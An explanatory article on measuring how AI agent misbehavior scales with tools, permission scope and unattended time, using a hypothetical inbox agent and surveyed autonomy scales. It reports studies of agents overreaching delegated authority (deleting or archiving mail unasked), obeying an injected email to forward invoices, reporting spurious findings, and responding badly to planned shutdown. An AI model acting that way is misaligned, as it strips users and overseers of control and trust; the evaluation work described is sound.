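# Evaluating AI agents across graded levels of autonomy and permission

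## What an AI agent is and what it can be given

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions through tools and see their results. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In an agent, some of the text the model produces serves as commands to do things like search a mailbox, open a file or run a program. The result of each command goes back to the model as new text, the model produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents, which write and run software, to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. It cites an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

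In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as three repeating steps (plan, act, observe). They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. The model does the planning, and the rest is done by the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory and carries out its actions. Reid and colleagues call the parts that add tools and memory the "scaffold", but "harness" in the wider sense includes these parts too.

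### One task at five settings

In a hypothetical case, Nadia runs a small office and wants an agent to tidy her work inbox, which holds 6,000 messages, most of them newsletters and promotions. She can set the agent up in at least five ways.

At setting one, the agent only advises. It has two tools (programs that the model can call to do a particular job), one that searches the mailbox and one that opens a message. The agent reads for a couple of minutes, then lists messages that Nadia could archive or delete. She does any archiving and deleting herself.

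At setting two, the agent gains tools to archive and delete messages, but the harness holds every proposed change to the mailbox until Nadia approves it. The approval setting is the rule that determines which actions need a human's consent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a common form of it in coding agents, where the harness allows every use of a given tool, asks a person case by case, or forbids the tool.

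At setting three the agent archives on its own but may not delete. Nadia can tell the agent not to delete, or she can look for software that makes deletion impossible. The software option is coarse, because Google grants programs access to a Gmail account in tiers, such as reading mail, editing labels or sending. A broader "modify" tier lets a program read, compose and send mail, and rules out only immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. No tier lets a program archive newsletters and do nothing else. Unless the harness restricts it further, an agent on the modify tier can put Nadia's mail in the trash and write to her clients.

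An agent's permission scope is everything the system technically lets it do, while its delegated authority is what the person or organization in charge has authorized it to do. At setting three, the permission scope includes trashing and sending, but the delegated authority goes no further than archiving. An overreach is an action that falls within the agent's permission scope but outside its delegated authority.

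At setting four, the agent acts freely and reports afterward. Nadia gives it full access to the mailbox, including permanent deletion, and a web browser so that it can unsubscribe her from mailing lists. She tells it to use its judgment, and an hour later it sends her a summary.

At setting five, the agent has the same tools and access, but it starts at one o'clock every morning and nobody watches it. Each night's work is one run, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until it stops. The record of the agent's steps during a run is called the trajectory. Nadia can read the trajectories, and she does so for the first week.

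An agent's runs differ even when its set-up stays the same, because the model's output varies. For this reason, the AI developer Anthropic runs each test task several times when it evaluates agents, and calls each attempt a trial. Gunsilius and colleagues, who study agents that analyze data, write the agent as a random function, Q = A_r(D, Ξ), where r is the instruction, D the data, Ξ the element of chance and Q the resulting analysis. The function A includes the model, the tools and the runtime configuration, which all stay fixed. In the inbox example, r is Nadia's request, D is her mail and Q is what happens to it. One night without incident is a single draw from that function. Adding a tool changes the function, so earlier draws may no longer show how the agent will behave.

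Nadia could also have tried all five settings on a copy of her mailbox in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching real systems. If the agent deleted an email from the copy, she would still have the original.

### Tools, permissions and time

From setting one to setting five, the agent gained more tools, a wider permission scope and longer periods of unattended work. The table lists these along with the approval setting, which strongly influences how long the agent works without a check.

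| Setting | Tools | Permission scope | What waits for Nadia | Unattended stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises | Search, open | Read | Nothing; she acts herself | A couple of minutes |
| 2. Proposes | Search, open, archive, delete | Read, archive, delete | Every change | Until the next click |
| 3. Archives | Search, open, general mailbox tool | Read, archive, trash, send | Nothing | About half an hour |
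| 4. Acts and reports | Mailbox tool, web browser | Full mailbox access, open web | Nothing | About an hour |
| 5. Runs nightly | Same as setting 4 | Same as setting 4 | Nothing | All night, for months |

The three can change independently. Only time changed between setting four and setting five. Nadia could also run the read-only adviser every night for a year, or give an agent the power to delete her whole mailbox but require it to ask before deleting each message. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give a similar pair of examples in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which presents one of several published scales of autonomy. An agent that can call only a calculator may run continuously in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop repeatedly for its user's feedback. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision. Even a very capable agent acts with little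 autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before every step.

Some official documents already treat these settings separately. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for information and media, distinguishes an agent's action-space (its tools and the permissions on them) from its autonomy (how far its instructions and the people around it leave decisions to it). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, proposes that user and agent agree on a written scope for each job, with separate fields for the allowed tools, the constraints on those tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. Each scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. Under that rule, Nadia's nightly agent could not run for months unless she renewed its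 scope.

Tools and permissions are the hardest of the three to separate, because a tool is of little use without some permission. They still differ: the same mailbox tool can only read mail on one of Google's tiers but can permanently delete it on another. Counting tools can also mislead. A computer-use agent has fewer tools than Nadia's adviser, but IMDA notes that its main tool is a computer with a browser, so it can take any action a person could take at that computer.

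Each of the three can serve as a dose, meaning the amount of one thing granted to an agent. Studying a dose's effect also requires knowing what counts as a bad result, which involves three distinctions that people often blur.

### Misbehavior and harm

Misbehavior is an agent's violation of an instruction, rule or limit, whether or not damage follows. Harm is actual damage to people, data, money or systems. The two often occur together, as when an agent told to leave a mailbox alone destroys part of it. The best-known example is an inbox deletion in February 2026.

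The hard case is an unauthorized deletion that harms nobody. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent which messages she might archive or delete. The agent supplies the list, but it also archives some threads and deletes a few emails. She checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions. In Nadia's terms, the agent had the instruction of setting one and the permission scope of setting four.

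Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent commits a breach whenever it exceeds what the user delegated, even if no harm results, because the user has lost some control over what happens in her name and, in professional settings, may have to answer for it. Harmless overreach is also worth counting because agents may overreach about as often whether or not the act would do harm. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks, starting from 44 documented cases of overreach, and ran four models on them in three harnesses. On matched tasks, agents went beyond their authorization in 17.9% of runs where the act would do direct harm and in 20.8% where it would not. If the difference is similarly small elsewhere, an agent's harmless overreach is a sign that it may also overreach in harmful ways. The percentages do not apply to ordinary use, since every task contains some pressure toward a known kind of overreach.

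Harm can also occur without misbehavior. Suppose Nadia authorizes an agent to delete all promotional emails older than six months, it deletes exactly those, and one of them held a travel voucher. She has lost money even though the agent followed her instruction. The agent may still have broken a rule set by the model's developer. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI discusses a nearly identical request and wants the agent to show the user what it would unsubscribe her from and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them. An agent that immediately starts deleting in bulk violates the *Model Spec*, even though the user asked for deletion. Anyone counting misbehavior therefore has to specify whose rules they are using.

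### Misbehavior and misuse

Misuse is a person's use of an agent to do something wrong. If Nadia has the agent search a shared mailbox for a colleague's medical letters and it obeys, the wrongdoing is hers. OpenAI similarly divides the risks of its models into harmful instructions, execution errors, and misaligned goals. In an execution error, the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. The misaligned goals category covers pursuit of the wrong objective. OpenAI includes simple misunderstanding here, as when a user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Errors and misunderstandings both count as misbehavior when they break an instruction or a limit, even if the agent did not intend to break it.

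An email from a stranger can produce a case that does not fit this division neatly. Suppose a message in Nadia's inbox tells the agent to forward her invoices to an outside address, and the agent does. This resembles misuse because there is a wrongdoer, but the stranger had no authority over the agent, and Nadia, who did, never asked for the invoices to be forwarded. OpenAI classifies being misled by a third party under misaligned goals. That seems right for the present purpose, because the agent had permission to send email but acted without authority when it forwarded the invoices. The event is both an attack and an overreach. Evaluations should still count attacked and unattacked runs separately, because the two may respond differently when agents are given more autonomy or permission. Most overreach does not need an attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authorization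 in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious ones.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an innocent request leads to a bad result. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A sound test at the usual threshold would produce a false positive about 5% of the time, but the agents reported an effect in 54% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent. The person asking did not request a false result and the agents crossed no permission boundary, so a strict count of broken limits would not include these cases. Whether they are misbehavior depends on whether honest statistics were an implied part of the job.

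### Capability and propensity

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how likely it is to misbehave when it has the opportunity. Reid and colleagues say evaluations should measure the two separately. They add that propensity is specific to particular deployment conditions, so when a deployer knows little about those conditions, evaluation has to rely on capability.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools. It finds that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer under pressure. A test that pushes models hard enough toward misbehavior mostly measures whether they are able to misbehave. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) classes a well-known test of "in-context scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, as a capability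 result because the set-up strongly nudged the models. It also warns that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

This distinction is hard to draw in practice when a behavior never appears. Suppose Nadia's agent has spent six months at setting three and has never deleted a message. The harness may have blocked deletion, the model may handle the tool too clumsily to delete anything, or nothing in six months of newsletters may have given it a reason to. It is also possible that the agent could have deleted messages, had occasion to, and kept to its instruction. Only this last explanation should reassure Nadia if she is considering setting four, and she can't tell from the clean record alone whether it is the right one.

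The same ambiguity arises in controlled experiments. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used prompts to push models toward various traits and measured how far they moved. One trait was the habit of offering opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Llama 3.2 stayed cautious on this trait even when prompted to do the opposite. It may have resisted the prompts, or it may have lacked the ability to follow them. A more capable model would be able to follow them, and might then lose the caution.

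Nadia's decision about setting four therefore depends on two questions that apply to any agent. The first is how misbehavior and harm change as each dose (tools, permission scope, length of unattended work) increases while the others stay fixed. The second is whether results at low settings predict an agent's behavior at high ones.

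## Scales of autonomy

A scale of autonomy sorts automated systems into numbered levels, from those that do little without a person to those that do everything alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known later scale is the one for cars from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the car helps with both steering and acceleration. At level 3, it drives itself, but a human has to take over when it cannot continue. At level 4, the car handles those situations itself, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

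Researchers have since written many scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, sorts them by whether the levels describe the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The same number can therefore mean different things on different scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several scales. Level 3 on a scale of human oversight means the AI acts unless a person vetoes the action. On a scale from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, it means the model chooses a single action from a menu that a human wrote. On one based on the work of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it means the agent can do tasks that take a person up to a few hours.

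### Ranking the user's role

Feng and colleagues, whose scale is now widely used, define each level of autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. They describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, keeping its model, computer, tools and task the same. The tools let it browse the web, run code, write documents and operate what is on the screen. Its task is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

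| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do | Examples, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports, completes code | Plans the work; invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks alongside the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
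| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent; cannot take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects; can set beforehand what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | Works around obstacles and delivers a finished report | Reads the logs; can shut the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

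Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the final report. At level 4 it has already decided to write a casual document in bullet points and only asks the user to approve that choice. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions, though they worry that users at level 4 will stop reading what they approve. They suspect the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody can step in. They allow exceptions for agents in a sandbox, and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

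The imaginary agent also illustrates Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since its level moves from 1 to 5 while its model, tools and environment stay fixed. A weak agent can also run at level 5 if its task is simple enough. They use this distinction to criticize the safety frameworks of AI companies, which often set risk thresholds by what a system can accomplish alone. If a level 5 agent can earn its own revenue and a level 4 agent fails the same test only because it needed one click of approval, the two pose similar risks.

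This separation of autonomy from capability is clearer at the ends of the scale than in the middle. A developer can easily build a harness that asks before every action or one that never asks, but an agent at level 3 or 4 must be able to recognize when it needs advice or when an action is consequential. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email and run commands on a computer, uses a six-level scale by Mirsky. To reach level 3 on that scale, an agent must notice when a task exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The study places its agents at level 2 because they managed files and sent emails by themselves but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Knowing when to consult a person thus raises an agent's level on Mirsky's scale, while consulting the user more often lowers it on Feng and colleagues' scale.

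Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by while the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. The evaluator first picks a success threshold, T. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches T counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at level 4. If it still falls short, the user also gives the kind of feedback expected at level 3, and the user's involvement keeps increasing in this way down to level 1. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it reaches T. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

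The procedure is only a sketch, and it partly undoes the separation it is meant to serve. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks alone, 75% when a user handles approvals and 90% when the user also gives advice. With no change in its design, the agent is level 5 if the threshold T is 50%, level 4 if T is 70% and level 3 if T is 85%. A better model in the same harness could also raise the level. The design still matters, since an agent that has to wait for approval will fail the first round, but much of the result depends on how much help the agent needs. The test also counts only task success, so an agent that finished its work by overreaching would pass.

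### Ranking the agent's abilities

Other scales rank ability openly. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, define five levels by what the agent can do, and match each to the security weaknesses that come with it:

- Level 1 agents follow scripts and remember nothing, like a chatbot that answers frequent questions. Their security risk is low.
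- Level 2 agents have limited memory and can plan for specific tasks, like Siri or Alexa. Attackers can steer them with malicious input.
- Level 3 agents plan, act, observe the result and coordinate several subtasks through tools. AutoGPT, an early agent built on a language model, is the example. Misuse of tools and corruption of the agent's memory become possible.
- Level 4 agents review their own past behavior and revise their strategies, as a system called Reflexion does. Errors in memory can reinforce themselves.
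- Level 5 agents have persistent goals, general abilities and human values. The survey's example is fictional: Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*.

Su and colleagues call the agent a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same words for the user instead, and in the opposite order, with "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3.

The top level requires alignment with human values, so good behavior is part of its definition. Su and colleagues warn that an agent might only appear aligned, but the scale still cannot be used to test independently whether more autonomy makes behavior worse.

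### Ranking accountability

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme they wrote for internal reviews at ExxonMobil, where they work. It gives each system two ratings, because a company may not want to answer for the consequences of an agent doing a whole job unaided, even if the agent could. The capability level, C1 to C5, ranks what the system can do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5, ranks how much accountability the organization is willing to take on.

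At A1 ("hands on"), a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time. At A2 ("instructions on"), the agent advises and people carry out the work. At A3 ("eyes on"), the agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision, and each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. At A4 ("mind on"), people set goals and limits in advance but don't supervise the steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 ("mind off"), people set only policies, and the agent makes the operating decisions.

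Reviewers assess capability first, and the C-level caps the A-level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then look for a level with acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one level below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is C3 and runs at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

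The A-level is close to delegated authority, but the system's permission scope may still be wider. Zheng and colleagues say that Feng and colleagues describe human roles clearly but give no procedure for assessing an agent's capabilities or the real-world consequences of a given level. The objection is fair, because an approver has the same role whether the change is to a spreadsheet or to a chemical plant.

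### Scoring the code

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code rather than running it. This code is the part of the harness that passes messages between models, tools and people. Their pilot covers ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scores each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the software directs the agents' interactions, how often it consults a human, and how well people can see what the system is doing.

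Many scores depend on a single setting, such as AutoGen's parameter for human input, which has three values. An application scores lower if it asks for input after every step, in the middle if it continues until someone ends the run, and higher if it never asks. Eight of the ten applications scored higher on actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code. Seven scored higher on environment, and seven on human input. All ten used some form of logging.

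Code inspection is inexpensive and avoids the danger of running an unknown agent, but readers disagree about what code permits. Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.67 on orchestration but only 0.30 on actions, because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to spot. The low agreement on actions is a serious problem because the available actions largely determine how much damage an agent could do. Code inspection also cannot reveal behavior that emerges only when the agent runs, and Feng and colleagues add that it misses how agent and user interact.

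### One coding agent on each scale

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how far the scales diverge. It reads and edits files, runs commands and keeps notes for later sessions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public information and places Claude Code between levels 1 and 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent works much like a simple chatbot in "plan mode" but takes many steps without asking when automatic approval is switched on. The other placements in the table come from applying each scale's definitions to the features listed in the index.

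| Scale | What it ranks | Claude Code's place | Effect of switching from plan mode to automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | 1 to 4 | Rises from about 1 to 4 |
| Su and colleagues | Agent's abilities | 3, arguably 4 | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | Agent's abilities | 4 | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | Accountability accepted | 2 to 4 | Rises from 2 to 3 or 4, depending on what the agent can reach |
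| Cihon and colleagues | Five features of the set-up | No single level | Raises the human-input score |

The agent has the same level on the ability scales in every mode, because its abilities do not change when a user turns off approvals. Zheng and colleagues give advanced coding agents as their example of C4. The last row is the least certain, because the method requires inspecting the source code and Claude Code's is closed.

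The user-role and accountability scales both depend on the mode, but they still group agents differently. Zheng and colleagues treat saving changes to a code repository as reversible, because a developer can restore the earlier version, so an agent that does this without asking can stay at A3. If the same agent could also send commands to an industrial chemical process, which they consider irreversible, it would need at least A4. It would be a 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale in both cases. A3 also includes both an agent that waits for approval of every action and one that acts freely on work that people can undo, but Feng and colleagues would put those two on different levels.

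Even scales with similar wording do not convert one to one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to AI agents. At level 3 of this scale, the system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues, who needed a minimum level of autonomy for their index, treat this as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

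### Order without distance

These levels are all ordinal, meaning they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. The step from level 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, and the labels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would carry the same information as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a study finds violation rates of 4%, 8% and 12% at levels 2, 3 and 4, the results show that violations rise with the level, but not that equal increases in autonomy produce equal increases in violations, because the even spacing of the levels comes from the labels. Averages also depend on the choice of labels. An agent at level 2 and another at level 4 average 3 under the usual labels and 6 under the alternative ones.

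The steps between levels often differ in kind as well as size. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale from 0 to 4 for deciding who should have access to which AI systems. At level 1, the system gains tools, which it uses within a single turn and with human confirmation. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it gets both longer runs and delegated authority over external actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. If misbehavior rose sharply between levels 2 and 3, an evaluator couldn't tell from the scale whether the longer runs or the wider authority had caused it.

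Two agents can also have the same autonomy level but very different permission scopes and run lengths. Nadia's inbox agent at setting four and the read-only adviser that runs every night for a year are both at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if neither ever stops to consult her. But the inbox agent has a wide permission scope and a short run, while the adviser has a narrow scope and works unattended for a very long time.

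Adding up separate scores does not solve this. Cihon and colleagues do not total theirs, but if lower, middle and higher counted as 1, 2 and 3, two of the applications they scored, AutoTx and h2oGPT, would both get 11 out of 15. The equal totals would conceal how the two differ. AutoTx uses preset tools inside a protected container and never consults the user. h2oGPT has some human input, but it can run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the machine it runs on. Whether one is more autonomous than the other depends on how much each attribute matters, which cannot be determined from the code.

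### The case for one number

Buyers and regulators have reasons to want a single level anyway. Regulators need something to attach duties to, and the SAE levels show that an ordinal scale can work for this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites the SAE levels as a precedent and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, with stricter controls at higher ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules without gradations would hold very different agents to the same standards, burdening the harmless ones and leaving the dangerous ones with too little oversight. Zheng and colleagues point out that the people who review agents in a large company include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and that these reviewers may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it.

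Levels can also help a buyer choose between products, even without a measure of the distance between levels 3 and 4. Staufer and colleagues found that chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. They placed Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, at 4 to 5 and found no published safety evaluation specific to it. Feng and colleagues suggest using levels to decide what to test, and propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run. For an agent at level 2 or 3, evaluators could concentrate on how it decides when to consult the user, and for one at level 4 or 5, on its long-term planning.

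These are good reasons to use a level to sort agents and decide which need closer review, but the level is not a measurement of risk. A scheme can keep the convenience of one number while losing less information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately and present them as a profile. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent platforms, makes autonomy and human control one of six axes and allows a range where common configurations differ. Toh and Jain assign a single tier, the highest indicated by any of their four axes, so modest capability does not offset a high level of autonomy.

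## Autonomy as a dose, and how to measure the response

In medicine, a dose-response curve plots how patients respond as the dose of a drug rises. An agent's autonomy level combines tools, permission scope and unattended time, and its dose-response curve plots how the rate or severity of misbehavior changes as one of these increases and everything else stays the same. Nadia could draw one by running her inbox agent many times on copies of her mailbox, first with permission to archive messages, then to trash them as well, then to delete them permanently. At each step she would count the runs in which the agent broke one of her instructions.

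### What must stay fixed

The model, harness, task, instructions and other doses must stay the same from one point on the curve to the next. If Nadia switched to a newer model on the day she allowed deletion, she could not tell which change had affected the agent's behavior.

Instructions can change by accident. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of overreach in simulated multi-agent systems, mistakenly told agents with independent rewards that their reward depended on both agents' scores. With a corrected prompt, agents in that condition crossed no boundary in 52 runs, but the earlier comparisons still contain the error. Even rewording a request without changing its meaning can affect performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that this made some of the 15 models they tested do noticeably worse.

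A study can also use the word "autonomy" for a change in something else. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026) compares three "autonomy configurations", in which the agent acts directly, plans first or reflects first. One model, deepseek-chat, acted on 43% of malicious tasks in the direct configuration, 10% when it planned first and none when it reflected first. This large effect comes from a change in the harness, since the agent gained no tools, permissions or time.

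The dose should be the amount of autonomy granted to the agent, which may differ from the amount it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Many runs are therefore long because something went wrong, and plotting violations against observed length would make length itself look harmful. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a length limit for each run and plotting violations against that limit.

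The unit used to measure a run's length also matters. Wang and colleagues list seven, including tool calls, clock time and changes to outside systems. In one run they describe, an agent with administrator access to a simulated company's chat took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. One altered a user account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

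### Opportunity and propensity

A curve of misbehavior against autonomy can rise because the agent has more opportunities to misbehave, or because it is more likely to misbehave at each one. An opportunity is a point in a run where the agent could break a rule and has some reason to, such as when it handles an unwanted email that it is allowed to archive but not delete.

Let p be the chance of misbehavior at each opportunity and n the number of opportunities. The agent gets past one opportunity cleanly with probability 1 − p, and past all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

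1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2%, this chance is about 2% for 10 opportunities, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. It passes 50% at 347 opportunities. An agent that meets 100 opportunities a night would have an 18% chance of at least one violation on the first night and an 86% chance within ten nights, even if its propensity never changed.

To compare models' propensities, an evaluator has to give them the same opportunities. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put ten models through the same 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. Every scenario contained a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond badly. The models' rates of misaligned behavior differed by as much as 62 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero and two Gemini models highest. The number of opportunities cannot explain that gap, but some of it may reflect capability, because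 the threats and opportunities were indirect and a model could miss them.

Opportunities are harder to hold fixed over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave the same stream of emails to agents with and without a lasting memory, and the agents with memory accumulated more violations. But the mix of emails also changed along the stream, so the emails rather than the memory could explain a steeper stretch of the curve. The study's later experiments repeat a fixed set of test messages to avoid this problem.

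A higher dose can also raise p itself. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 103 scenarios in which the user sets a safety rule and returns to the task later. In its inbox example, the user asks the agent to get approval before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, she asks it to resume cleaning but doesn't repeat the rule, and it starts deleting. GPT-5.5 finished the task while breaking the rule in 12.4% of runs with a long history and no reminder, compared with 1.0% with a short history and 1.0% with a long history and a restated rule. More opportunities cannot explain this rise, because the final task was the same.

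### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every opportunity carries the same chance p and that what happens at one does not affect the others. Suppose 100 offices use the same inbox agent. In half of them, nothing in the mail leads the agent to break a rule, so p is zero. In the other half, p is 0.4%. After 1,000 opportunities each, about 49 offices should have had at least one violation, all of them in the second half. Using the average p of 0.2% for every office, the formula would predict 86.

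Real agents show the same pattern. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each offering an authorized route and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 57.1% of runs. Over four attempts at each task, it overreached at least once on 66% of tasks. That share would have been about 97% if every task carried the same chance of overreach, but the agent tended to overreach repeatedly on the same tasks and stay within bounds on the others.

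Differences within a single run work in the opposite direction. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general form of the formula, which gives each opportunity its own chance:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two opportunities with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of at least one violation. If the chances are instead 0% and 100%, the average is still 50% but a violation is guaranteed. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few cases with the highest chances of a violation, which a small test can easily miss.

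An agent's earlier actions can also change its later ones. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small models queues of ten requests, such as files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for example because of an active legal hold. They ran each queue in two versions that differed only in the third item, which was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted. Deleting the file whose hold had been lifted was correct, but it made the agents more likely to delete the file still on hold. Violations rose most for Nemotron-3.5, from 84 in 1,536 runs to 813. They rose for all 13 models, though only slightly for some.

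Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result that does not need independence. Suppose that as long as a run has had no violations, the chance of one at the next opportunity is at least some positive ε, whatever else has happened. The chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is then a product of n factors, each at most 1 − ε, so the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. It is hard to show that such an ε exists.

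### Measures of misbehavior and harm

The most common outcome measure is the violation rate, the share of runs that contain at least one act of misbehavior. It treats a run with one violation the same as a run with fifty. Violations per action distinguishes these runs, but it can fall because the agent does more harmless work. If Nadia's agent commits one violation in 20 actions and then one in 200 because it reads more mail, its rate per action falls by 90% even though its behavior hasn't improved.

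Dividing by opportunities avoids this, provided the evaluator can count them. The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool well, −1 for misusing it and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. The denominator is useful here, but the score mixes clumsiness with misbehavior.

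None of these rates includes severity, which is how much damage an act does. Expected harm combines the two. For each kind of act, the evaluator multiplies its probability in a run by its severity, then adds the results:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th kind of act and sᵢ is its severity. If an act can happen several times in a run, its expected count replaces the probability. The figures below are invented, and severity is measured in minutes of Nadia's time.

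| Act | Probability per run | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives a message she needed | 5% | 1 minute | 0.05 minutes |
| Sends a client an unauthorized email | 0.5% | 60 minutes | 0.30 minutes |
| Permanently deletes a contract | 0.1% | 600 minutes | 0.60 minutes |
| Total | | | 0.95 minutes |

Deletion is the rarest act but causes almost two thirds of the expected harm. A cruder scale can lose this information. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores agents from 0 to 3 and gives a 1 to both a likely mild outcome and a possible severe one.

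### Why permissions and time have different effects

Permission scope mainly limits how severe an act can be. If Nadia removes permanent deletion from the agent's scope, the agent's expected harm in the table drops from 0.95 to 0.35 minutes, while its violation rate barely changes. This limit holds however the agent behaves, because the system will not carry out permanent deletions.

More time mainly gives an agent more opportunities to act. If Nadia lets the agent work ten times as long on similar mail, it will perform about ten times as many acts of each kind, but the worst single act is still deleting a contract.

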